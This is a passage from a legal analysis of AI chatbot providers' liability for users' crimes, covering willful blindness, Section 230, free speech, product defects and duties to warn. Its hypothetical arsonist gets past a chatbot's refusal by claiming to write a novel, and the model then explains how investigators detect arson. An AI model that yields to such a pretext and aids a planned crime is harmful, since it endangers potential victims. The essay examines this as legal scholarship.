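A company knows things only through its employees, so the law usually treats what they learn on the job, and have a duty to deal with, as the company's knowledge. A reviewer's note is therefore strong evidence of what the provider knew, even if no manager saw it. If the reviewer wrote that a user had named his victim and bought a gun, the provider could hardly argue that only the reviewer knew.

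It is harder to decide what a reviewer understood from a message. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), record companies sued a video site whose employees had seen some of the infringing videos. The court held that seeing the videos did not prove the employees knew about the infringement. An employee might have watched for only a few seconds, or been checking for obscenity and ignored the music. Similarly, a reviewer who opens a long chat to check a warning about self-harm may not notice two questions about a warehouse.

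The court went further in *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* (2025). Vimeo's employees knew that the 281 videos still in dispute contained copyrighted music, but this did not make it obvious that the users lacked a license or other lawful excuse. Similarly, a reviewer of chats may see that someone is asking about arson investigations without knowing whether he is a novelist. The comparison is weaker if the user has said what he intends to do, because judging a threat does not require expertise in copyright law.

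An unread flag is weaker evidence of knowledge than a note. The *Model Penal Code* defines knowledge as awareness, and a classifier is not aware of anything in the legal sense. In the closest Supreme Court decision, *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), a worker had received documents about his retirement plan but said he had not read them. The Court unanimously held that receiving the documents did not by itself give him "actual knowledge" of their contents, but added that evidence of willful blindness could still matter. If courts apply that reasoning to chatbots, a flag in an unopened queue would not prove that the provider knew about a user's plan, but it could help prove that the provider was avoiding the information.

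How much a filter's flag helps prove willful blindness depends on the filter's accuracy and on what the staff know about it. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 conversations, and 20 of the users are really planning violence. An employee who knows only that the filter flagged a particular user should put the chance of a real plan at 2%, which is not a high probability. But suppose the company's tests show that 80% of conversations with the highest score involve a real plan. A manager who knows this and tells staff not to open those conversations could meet both requirements of *Global-Tech*.

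Some laws can treat an organization as notified of a message that nobody read. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs many American business transactions, notice to an organization takes effect when it would have reached the right employee had the organization exercised due diligence. But this rule covers commercial dealings, and such notice is not enough under a criminal statute that requires knowledge.

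The relevant information may also be split among several employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn cash by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000 but together for more. The bank had to report cash transactions above that amount and did not. The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so the bank could know the law through one employee and the facts through another. An appeals court approved, reasoning that companies divide up their work and that a bank should not escape liability because no single employee had all the information.

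Critics object that combining what several employees knew can attribute a guilty mind to a company when none of them had one. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued that the Bank of New England case was about willful blindness and that lawyers had read too much into it. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, another federal appeals court refused to let jurors find that a company knew something by adding up what different employees knew. Even the Bank of New England court did not rely only on combined knowledge. The offense also required willfulness, and the court pointed to evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty to report.

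The critics have the better argument when a crime requires intent. If one employee knows that a user owns a gun and another knows that he hates his neighbor, neither has decided to help him kill anyone, and combining their knowledge does not amount to such a decision. Aggregation makes more sense for a duty to report or to take care, because a company can breach such a duty by failing to combine its information.

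### The case against a provider that does not look

A prosecutor could argue that a provider is willfully blind if it stores its users' chats but avoids reviewing them. The argument runs as follows:

1. The provider believes it highly probable that some users are preparing crimes with its model.
2. It could find out who they are by searching its logs.
3. It deliberately chooses not to search.
4. A court should therefore treat it as knowing what the search would have revealed.
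5. That knowledge makes it responsible for helping with the crimes.

The provider could hardly deny that some users are preparing crimes, but it would argue that such general knowledge was not enough for liability in *Tiffany*. The prosecutor could reply that the landlord in *Omega* was held liable without knowing who the counterfeiters were. But that landlord had a limited number of tenants at a property with a history of counterfeiting, while a provider would have to search the chats of millions of people, almost all of them innocent. The prosecutor's argument would be much stronger if the provider had reason to suspect a smaller group, such as accounts that all use the same prompt for building bombs.

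Whether a search would reveal the offenders is a question of fact. People planning crimes often write what innocent people write, so even a thorough search may leave the provider with a list of suspects but no high probability that any particular one is an offender. A court should not treat a provider as knowing more than it would have learned by searching.

The provider would also say that it has no duty to look. The Supreme Court required deliberate action in *Global-Tech*, and leaving a log unread is not obviously an action. But the Court cited appeals court decisions as agreeing with its test even though they described this requirement more loosely, including one in which a defendant had "intentionally failed to investigate". Because an unread log might not be enough, a prosecutor would look for something more active, such as an instruction to close a queue, delete an alert or stop linking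 accounts.

Privacy is a more persuasive reason for not searching. People tell chatbots about illnesses, marriages and legal problems, and a company may leave their chats unread for the same reason a landlord does not open tenants' mail. Under *Heredia*, a good motive is not a complete defense, because prosecutors do not have to prove a bad one. But motive still matters as evidence. Pentalpha lost partly because the Court could see no innocent reason for its conduct. A provider that promised its users privacy before any suspicion arose has an obvious innocent reason. That excuse would be much weaker if the company read the same chats to improve its products but refused to read them for safety.

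The weakest step in a willful blindness argument is from knowledge to responsibility. Willful blindness can only replace knowledge, so the doctrine matters most where a statute requires nothing more. Aiding a federal crime requires intent, so a prosecutor who proved that a provider was willfully blind to a user's plan would still have to prove that it wanted the plan to succeed. In the Cox case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that knowing about copyright infringement and failing to stop it does not make a service provider liable.

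Prosecutors do not need to prove willful blindness where recklessness is enough. A Just Security guide discusses *People v. Knoller* (2007), in which the defendant's two large dogs killed her neighbor. The defendant had disregarded advice to muzzle and train the dogs, and there had been about 30 incidents in which they threatened people or other dogs or were out of control. California's supreme court held that murder by implied malice requires awareness of endangering another person's life. Prosecutors did not have to show that she had avoided learning of the danger, because she had ignored warnings about it. By analogy, the guide suggests that a developer could face criminal liability if it rejected feasible safeguards after repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model to cause specific, imminent and serious harm.

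Florida's investigation of OpenAI could turn on either willful blindness or "conscious disregard of known dangers", according to Ramsden and Loring (2026) in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*. They argue that automation does not rule out liability if people had the relevant knowledge when they designed the system or set its policies. They compare the records Florida is seeking with the evidence in a New Mexico case, in which a jury found Meta civilly liable after hearing that it had received repeated warnings about harm to children. Such records could show that managers disregarded a risk, but they would be weaker evidence that anyone knew, or avoided learning, about the Florida State University gunman in particular.

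### Four ways of not knowing

The choices a provider makes about storage and review affect how strong these arguments are.

A provider that never stores chats is difficult to call willfully blind. It decided not to keep them before it had reason to suspect any particular user, and it can cite privacy and security to justify that decision. A manager's email proposing to delete everything so that "nobody can say we knew" would weaken that defense, but prosecutors would still have to prove a belief about some particular crime. The company would be in more danger if the police warned it about a named customer and it then stopped storing his chats, which would resemble Pentalpha's decision to keep its lawyer uninformed.

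If a provider stores chats but never scans them, jurors may find its ignorance hard to forgive, because the incriminating messages are on its own servers. But until someone gives it a reason to look, its legal position is much the same as that of a provider that stores nothing. It would have such a reason if a woman wrote to say that her former husband was using the chatbot to plan her murder, and gave his email address. If her letter convinced an employee that the plan was probably real, and the employee refused to open the man's account so as not to have to deal with it, both requirements of *Global-Tech* would be met.

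A provider that scans chats and ignores the flags is in the worst position of the four. Its software has already picked out particular conversations, so it cannot argue that finding them would have required searching everyone's. It might still have an innocent explanation, such as a sudden backlog or a filter that is nearly always wrong. Understaffing the review team would usually be negligent, or reckless if managers knew the danger. Ignoring the flags becomes willful blindness if managers believe the most serious ones are probably accurate and leave them unread to avoid finding out.

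Some providers review flagged chats but set a high threshold for acting on them. Willful blindness is usually the wrong accusation in these cases, because the reviewers know what the user wrote. The dispute is about whether the company should have acted on it. A high threshold for action could be a reasonable way to avoid reporting people who are writing fiction to the police. A high threshold for review would look worse if the company had raised it to keep its staff from seeing cases they would have to deal with.

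Partial monitoring does not by itself prove willful blindness. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), record companies argued that Vimeo was willfully blind to infringing music because it checked its videos for infringing images but not for music. The court disagreed, saying that a company that volunteers to look for one thing does not take on a duty to look for everything. The ruling also relied on the copyright statute, but its reasoning would help a provider that scans for child abuse images but not for arson plans.

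### The incentive not to look

If liability depends on knowledge, a company can reduce its exposure by learning less. Two early internet defamation cases made this problem famous.

In *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc.* (1991), the publisher of an online newsletter sued CompuServe over statements in a rival newsletter available through its service. CompuServe had not reviewed the rival newsletter before it appeared. A federal court ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a library or a newsstand, which is liable for a defamatory publication only if it knew or had reason to know what the publication contained.

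Prodigy, a competing service, presented itself as suitable for families. It had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive language, and volunteers who could remove posts. In October 1994, an anonymous user of its financial bulletin board accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont, Inc. v. Prodigy Services Co.* (1995), a New York court held that Prodigy's control over content made it a publisher, like a newspaper, and so potentially liable for what its users wrote. Prodigy was in a worse position than CompuServe because it had tried to moderate what users posted. Congress responded in 1996 with a law that protects websites from this kind of liability, but it is disputed whether the law covers text that a chatbot writes.

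Suppose two chatbot providers each have 100 users who are planning violence. The first provider reads every flagged chat and stops 90 of the users, but its reviewers misjudge the other ten. The victims of those ten can sue with the reviewers' notes as evidence. The second provider reads nothing and stops nobody, and all 100 crimes take place. Under a rule that makes a company liable only for plans its staff have read about, the first provider could lose ten lawsuits and the second would lose none.

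The fashion designers who supported Tiffany similarly predicted that eBay would have no incentive to search for counterfeits if it were liable only for those that brands reported, and that brands would have to police the site "24 hours a day". The court in *Tiffany* replied that eBay had a commercial reason to search, because customers who received fakes complained and might leave. But it acknowledged that eBay also earned fees from counterfeits that nobody detected. A chatbot provider may have less commercial reason to search, because the victim of a planned crime is often not its customer, and its customers are the people most likely to complain about monitoring.

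Justice Sotomayor raised the same concern in the Cox case. She warned that under the majority's rule, Cox would not risk liability if it abandoned its policy of responding to infringement.

Willful blindness solves only part of this problem. It prevents a company from benefiting when it ignores a specific, strong suspicion, but it does not require the company to look for grounds for suspicion. Under a negligence rule, a company can be liable for what it should have discovered, but only if it had a duty of care.

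### What the warehouse provider avoided learning

The reviewer in the warehouse example read the first account's chats, so the provider had actual knowledge of what the man had typed, but it did not necessarily know that he was planning a fire. She found a breach of the rules, but may have thought he was probably a writer or a worried business partner. If so, she did not believe that arson was highly probable. She also wasn't avoiding the truth when she closed the account without calling the police, since she had already read all the chats.

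The second account gives a prosecutor more evidence. Suppose the man pays with the same card and uses the same phone. An employee in billing sees that the card belonged to a banned customer, an engineer sees that the phone is in use again, and the reviewer remembers the questions about arson. A filter flags the new chats, but nobody opens them before the fire. No single employee knows that the man who asked about the warehouse is back.

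A court following *Bank of New England* could combine these pieces and find that the company knew he had returned, though a court that agreed with the critics would refuse to combine them. Even with the pieces combined, the company would know only that a suspicious customer had evaded a ban, not that there was a high probability he would burn the building.

The case would change if the reviewer had told her manager she was almost certain the man was planning a fire, and the manager had then ordered the team not to check whether he had opened another account. That order would be a deliberate act concerning one identifiable person, so a court could treat the company as knowing that he was back and planning arson. A charge of aiding him would generally still require proof that the manager meant to help.

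## Whether the answer is protected speech, a platform's content or a product

Suppose the guard's family sues the provider because its chatbot told the man how investigators recognize arson. Before the court considers what the provider knew or intended, the provider may raise two defenses that could end the case. The first is Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, which shields online services from liability for information supplied by others. The second is the First Amendment, which protects speech, including some dangerous speech. The provider may have trouble using both, because a company that has called an answer someone else's content cannot easily call it its own speech. The family may try to avoid both defenses by arguing that the chatbot is a defective product.

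### Who created or developed the answer

Congress passed Section 230 in response to the Prodigy ruling. It forbids courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for the creation or development of the information. A text can therefore have several providers, and Section 230 does not protect a company that helped to create it.

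The leading case on how much help counts as development is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A website for people seeking roommates made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and filtered listings by the answers. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop any illegally discriminatory content that resulted. The site kept its immunity for an open box where users could write what they liked. Under the court's test, a company helps develop content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Correcting the spelling in a libelous post is not a material contribution, but turning a denial of theft into an accusation by deleting the word "not" is.

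Search engines usually pass this test. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because a search result showed his name beside the words "indecency with a child", which came from a different case on the same web page. He lost because Google had only reproduced someone else's text.

A chatbot provider could argue that its model does much the same with more sources, since it learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's own words. The statute gives this argument some support because it covers software that can "digest", reorganize or translate content. OpenAI publicly defended itself over the Florida State University shooting by saying that ChatGPT gave information found "broadly across public sources", which could become a similar argument. But information being public does not show that somebody else wrote the answer.

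The argument that the model writes new text is stronger. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, point out that models usually compose answers by predicting the next words rather than copying a source. An older version of ChatGPT wrongly reported that Lemley had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, and it is hard to identify any other "provider" of that accusation.

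Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar point during the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), a suit over YouTube's recommendation of Islamic State videos. He said that artificial intelligence "generates poetry" and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, "and that is not protected". Companies' opponents often cite the remark, but he immediately added "let's assume that's right" and asked about recommendations. The Court disposed of the case without interpreting Section 230, because the claim was as weak as the one in *Taamneh*.

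Henderson and his co-authors expect the legal status of a chatbot's answer to depend on how the system works. A system that only quotes web pages resembles a search engine, while one that retrieves pages and paraphrases them is harder to classify. Even when an answer is a quotation, the company's system can be the source of the error. They describe one that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with text from a web page's list of things not to do.

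Henderson and colleagues also identify a perverse incentive. Hiring people to write model answers and correct bad ones makes a chatbot safer, but it also makes the company look more like the author of what the chatbot produces. They suggest relying on another part of Section 230, which protects good-faith removal of objectionable material, so that safety work does not increase a company's liability.

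### What courts have decided so far

No American appeals court has settled whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answers. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's survey from August, calls this an issue of first impression and collects rulings on related questions. A federal court in California held in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) that a platform does not lose Section 230 protection by using AI to moderate posts. But in *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) and *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), where Meta's tools had allegedly enhanced or revised advertisements, the same court treated it as a question of fact whether Meta had contributed enough to lose that protection.

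*Bouck* is the more recent of the two, but it carries limited weight because the judge had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true and other courts need not follow the decision, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes. Still, if Meta can become a co-creator of an advertisement by revising it, a company whose chatbot composes an entire answer should qualify more easily.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) shows how a First Amendment defense can undermine one based on Section 230. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's algorithm showed her a video of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves. The Supreme Court had recently treated a platform's selection of posts as the platform's own expression. The appeals court reasoned that TikTok's recommendations were likewise its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. A chatbot provider that claims its answers as protected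 expression could face the same argument against Section 230 immunity.

A German court has treated AI-generated text from Google as Google's own speech, according to Marcus in *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*. The court was not interpreting Section 230, but it rejected the idea that the words belong to somebody else.

Section 230 is valuable to companies partly because it can end a case before the other side obtains internal records. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it this protection. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warns that companies will face long and costly lawsuits as a result. A chatbot provider in that position would probably have to hand over the prompt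 log and its reviewers' notes, even if it eventually won on Section 230.

Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, so federal prosecutors could charge a provider with aiding arson even if every word of the answer came from somebody else. The statute has no general exemption for state prosecutors, because it also bars liability under inconsistent state laws. In *Backpage.com v. McKenna* (2012), a federal judge blocked a Washington criminal statute partly for this reason. Congress later allowed some state prosecutions over prostitution and sex trafficking, but not over shootings or arson. If OpenAI could persuade a court that ChatGPT's answers were other people's information, Florida's criminal theory might fail before anyone examined intent.

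### Incitement and instructions

First Amendment protection does not depend on who supplied the information. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court protected a demonstrator who shouted about taking the street "later", because he was not calling for immediate action.

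Few chatbot answers would meet that test. In the warehouse example, the chatbot's explanation came during three weeks of planning and did not urge the man to do anything. If *Brandenburg* were the only rule, the First Amendment would protect the explanation.

Courts apply a different rule to speech that helps someone commit a crime. In *United States v. Freeman* (1985), a tax protester lectured on avoiding tax and helped some people prepare false returns. The appeals court overturned most of his convictions because the jury should have considered whether the lectures were protected advocacy, but it upheld those where he had helped with the returns. A chatbot's answer to one person's request is more like that help than like a lecture.

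*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) extended this reasoning to a book. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding him. The appeals court let the suit proceed, holding that detailed instructions for murder were not abstract advocacy. The parties settled before trial.

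Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals, and argued that the First Amendment protected it anyway. The court acknowledged that such evidence of intent would be rare. Henderson and his co-authors therefore expect the ruling to apply to AI companies only in extreme circumstances, such as when someone tunes a model specifically to assist crimes. Most AI companies forbid the criminal use that Paladin conceded it intended.

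The subject of the answer also matters, because a manual for killing has fewer innocent uses than an explanation of arson investigation, which can help insurers, firefighters and novelists. A court could hold a provider liable for step-by-step help with a murder and still protect the answer in the warehouse example.

### Whether a model's words are speech

All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to make that assumption in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words.

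Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once been allowed to do for young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why the comparison held. She drew on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a platform's owners make an expressive choice when they leave an AI model to decide which posts are hateful.

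The TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief arguing that model output lacks the human intent that makes words expressive. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that words strung together are plainly speech and that the real question is who is speaking. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory".

Goldman's argument is stronger, at least on readers' rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad without asking whether the foreign governments that sent it had any rights. A person who asks a chatbot about politics or medicine has a similar interest in the reply. But human beings wrote the propaganda, which weakens the comparison.

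The parties in *Garcia* settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Later decisions have not answered the question either. In April 2026, a federal judge in California let a suit proceed over ChatGPT's alleged role in a man killing his mother and himself, but the dispute was about whether to wait for related state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In July, a Delaware judge left several new issues open in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google. According to Claims Journal (2026), one was his claim that Google had deliberately built a bias against him into its model, an admission he said appeared in the chatbot's answers.

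OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia in May 2025. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the court relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings that it makes mistakes, which meant that no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. Such warnings would do little to protect a provider accused of helping with a crime, because an arsonist can use a correct answer even if a notice beneath it says it may be wrong.

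### Whether the chatbot is a product

Product liability can make a company pay for a defect without proof that anyone was careless, but courts have generally refused to apply it to ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished them by comparing a chart to a compass and the encyclopedia to a book about using one. A chatbot has features of both, since people use it as a tool but it produces text.

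In *Garcia*, Conway allowed product claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Design claims can also avoid Section 230. In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), for example, Georgia's supreme court let a suit proceed over a filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged fast driving.

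Goldman argues that the division is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His objection is persuasive for some claims but not others. If the guard's family argues that the model should have refused to explain arson investigations, a court must judge the explanation's content. If they argue that the provider let a banned customer return with the same card and phone, the content hardly matters. The lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting also include design claims.

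Legislatures can also regulate what a tool does without waiting for courts to classify it. On August 1, 2026, Minnesota banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualized images of people without their consent. Companies can face fines of $500,000 (TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026)). In September, a federal judge refused Musk's company's request to block the law, although the US Justice Department had supported the request (Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026)). A ban on one function is easier to define than a ban on answers that help criminals, because the same answers may be lawful for everyone else.

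### What the user's prompt changes

A user who works hard to extract an answer becomes partly its author. Henderson and his co-authors compare a person who asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed with one who asks for a story in which Brian Lee commits a robbery. If the model invents a robbery in reply to the first person, the false accusation comes from the model. The second person asked for fiction and is responsible if he passes it off as fact. Henderson and his co-authors add that someone who manipulates a model with elaborate prompts may be a superseding cause, a later actor whose conduct relieves an earlier one of liability.

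xAI has taken this position in court. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, reports that the company sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used its Grok chatbot to generate child sexual abuse material. At the same time, xAI was defending suits that blamed the company for what Grok makes. Both could be right, since Section 230 allows for more than one creator.

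In the warehouse example, the provider has a better version of the co-author argument. Its explanation of arson investigations was lawful, and only the man's plan made it assistance. Under *Roommates.com*, the provider could say that the man alone supplied the unlawful part. The family would reply that they are suing over the useful part, which the model wrote. To accept the provider's argument, a court would have to stretch the test, which concerns unlawful content rather than lawful content used unlawfully.

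The same prompts can hurt the provider because they indicate why the user wants the answer. Paladin sold its book to strangers, whereas a chatbot receives the user's purpose along with the request. If the man had written that he was going to burn the warehouse, an explanation of how to fool investigators would look much more like Freeman's help with the tax returns, but the exchange would still not prove that anyone at the company meant to help him.

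His claim to be writing a novel makes him more responsible for the answer, because he lied to get it, and gives the provider a lawful reason for having supplied it. But the model had already refused once, and the earlier questions concerned a real building. The family could argue that a system is badly designed if such an easy excuse can get around its refusal.

### The warehouse under each reading

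The table considers only claims about the explanation of arson investigations.

| How the court classifies the answer | Civil suit by the guard's family | State charge of aiding arson | Federal charge of aiding arson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's information, rearranged | Section 230 bars it | Section 230 probably bars it | Section 230 does not apply |
| New text that the provider helped create | No Section 230 defense | No Section 230 defense | Section 230 does not apply |
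| Speech | Probably fails without intent to help criminals | Requires intent to help | Requires intent to help |
| Not speech | No First Amendment defense, but the family must still prove its claim | Still requires intent to help | Still requires intent to help |
| Part of a product | The family may succeed by proving a design defect | No difference | No difference |

The answer is most likely both new text and speech. The provider would then lose its Section 230 defense but would probably defeat a claim based on the explanation alone, because nothing suggests that it wanted to help arsonists. A product claim would not require the family to prove intent. Florida and other states let injured bystanders bring such claims, so it would not matter that the guard never used the chatbot.

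The family could also complain that the provider warned nobody after its reviewer read the chats, and this complaint does not depend on the chatbot's answer. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a modeling website knew two men were using it to find women to rape and did not warn her. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because she was not suing over anything a user had posted. The guard's family could make the same argument about the provider's silence, but they would have to show that the provider owed him a warning.

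## Foreseeability and the duty to protect victims

The guard's family would sue the provider for negligence over its silence. They would have to show that the provider owed the guard a duty of care, that it breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company, and that the breach caused his death. Foreseeability matters to all three elements, but in a different way for each.

### Duty, breach and cause

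In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Co.* (2011), California's supreme court distinguished how foreseeability applies to duty, breach and causation. A truck driver had stopped beside a freeway to eat a snack, in a spot meant for emergencies. A motorist veered off the road, hit the truck and died. A judge deciding duty considers the general kind of conduct, such as whether stopping beside a freeway tends to lead to collisions. The jury decides breach by considering how likely a collision was where this driver stopped. It decides causation by considering whether this collision was the sort of harm that made stopping there careless. The court upheld a verdict that put 10% of the fault on the truck driver.

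Foreseeability is easy to show at the duty stage against a large chatbot provider. A company that builds software to detect planned violence has anticipated that some users will plan it. But courts do not impose a duty for every foreseeable harm. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed other considerations, including moral blame, the burden on the defendant and the consequences for the community. A provider would stress the burden and the consequences for the community, because a duty to act on worrying chats could send the police to many people who were writing fiction or venting.

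Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for breach in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. Under it, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose that one in 1,000 users who write a certain kind of message would go on to kill someone, and that calling the police would stop half of them. Each call would then prevent 0.0005 deaths on average. At $13 million a life, close to the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, a call is worth $6,500. The company can weigh that against the time its staff and the police would spend, and the harm to the person questioned, who in 999 cases out of 1,000 would not have killed anyone. If one in 20 such users would kill, a call would be worth $325,000, and the company would find it hard to justify not calling.

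These figures are invented, and jurors rarely reason this way. They also know the outcome when they judge whether it was foreseeable. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those who judged the risk beforehand thought it should, but 57% of those told that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent. Jurors reading a prompt log can make the same mistake, because after a killing the worst messages stand out from thousands of ordinary ones.

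At the last stage, the family must show that the guard would probably have lived if the provider had been careful, and that his death was connected closely enough to the carelessness for the law to hold the provider responsible, which lawyers call proximate cause. Suppose a provider carelessly ignores a user who is planning a shooting, and he instead uses the account to write a false insurance claim. Closing the account would have prevented the insurer's loss, but that loss is unrelated to the danger the provider ignored.

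### When a deliberate crime breaks the chain

A provider's lawyers will argue that the criminal, not the company, caused the harm. The default rule in section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil law, favors them. If a defendant's carelessness only gave someone the opportunity to commit a deliberate crime, the crime normally relieves the defendant of liability, unless the defendant should have realized that someone might take the opportunity.

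In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a tank car derailed and gasoline ran into a street in Louisville. A man struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if the man had been lighting a cigar, because it should have expected people to smoke nearby. The railroad would not be liable if he had meant to start a fire, because it was not required to expect arson.

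Section 449 covers cases in which the risk of the crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. In *Hines v. Garrett* (1921), a train carried a young woman past her stop, and the conductor told her to walk back through an area known for vagrants and crime. Two men raped her on the way. Virginia's highest court held that the attacks did not relieve the railroad of responsibility, because the danger of an attack was the reason the conductor should not have sent her there.

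A chatbot provider that fails to report a planned shooting is closer to the railroad in *Hines*, since the only reason to report the plan is that the user may carry it out. But section 449 applies only if the defendant was negligent, and a company that owed no duty was not negligent. A dispute over whether the user's crime broke the chain of causation therefore usually becomes a dispute over whether the company owed a duty.

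### Harmful answers and silence

American courts distinguish between creating a risk and failing to protect someone from a risk that another person created. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first driver to reach a disc jockey who was traveling around the city. Two teenagers raced to find him and forced a car off the road, killing its driver. The station was liable because its contest had created the danger, and the driver's family did not need to show a special relationship with the station.

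People harmed by a chatbot's user can make a similar argument about the model's answers. If a model encouraged a violent user or improved his plan, the company helped create the danger, and ordinary duties of care apply. The argument is much weaker when plaintiffs complain that the company stayed silent, because there is no general duty to rescue strangers or control other people. They then need an exception to that rule, and three are plausible.

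### The therapist's duty

The most famous exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman whom the psychologist could readily identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but released him because he seemed rational. The psychologist's superior then directed that nobody take further action to detain him. Two months later, Poddar killed Tarasoff without anyone having warned her or her parents.

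The court held that if a therapist determines, or under the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The plaintiff must therefore show that the defendant had a special relationship with the dangerous person, that the defendant recognized or should have recognized the danger, and that the victim was within the scope of the duty.

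The third requirement has often decided cases. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill a young child in his neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. California's supreme court found no duty to warn because he had not indicated which child. Washington's supreme court took a broader view in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), allowing a claim against a psychiatrist whose patient had not named the people he later killed.

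The best objection to extending *Tarasoff* to chatbot providers is that they have no comparable relationship with their users. A therapist meets a patient, forms a clinical judgment, and may be able to have the patient committed to a hospital, whereas a provider sees text from millions of people and can do little except close accounts. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the federal appeals court for California held that a social network had no special relationship with its users, in a case about a man who died from drugs he had arranged to buy through the site.

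That objection is stronger when no one has read the chats. Once a trained investigator has studied a user's messages and judged him dangerous, she has done part of what the psychologist did in *Tarasoff*. She may also know more about his plans than his therapist does. But she has no power over him, and courts would have to decide whether her knowledge can make up for that lack of control.

### Handing a tool to a dangerous person

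To prove negligent entrustment, a plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied something to a person despite knowing, or having reason to know, that the person was likely to use it dangerously, and that the person then caused harm with it. In *Delana v. CED Sales* (2016), a mother called a gun shop in Missouri and begged its manager not to sell a gun to her mentally ill daughter. The shop sold the daughter a gun, and within an hour she had killed her father. The state's supreme court let the mother sue for negligent entrustment.

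Plaintiffs could compare a provider that keeps serving a user whom its staff consider dangerous to the shop. The provider has more control than the shop because it can end the user's access at any time. However, the rule traditionally covers physical things, and access to a model is a service. Courts could overcome that objection, but the requirement of knowledge is a more serious obstacle. A provider usually learns that a user is dangerous only after he has started using the model, and if it then closes his account, it is no longer supplying someone it knows to be dangerous.

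A second account revives the claim only if the provider had reason to know who had opened it. Under the *Restatement*, "reason to know" depends on the facts a defendant already has and does not require the defendant to investigate. A matching payment card in the provider's records might be enough, but a new email address and a new phone would not be.

### Starting to help and doing it badly

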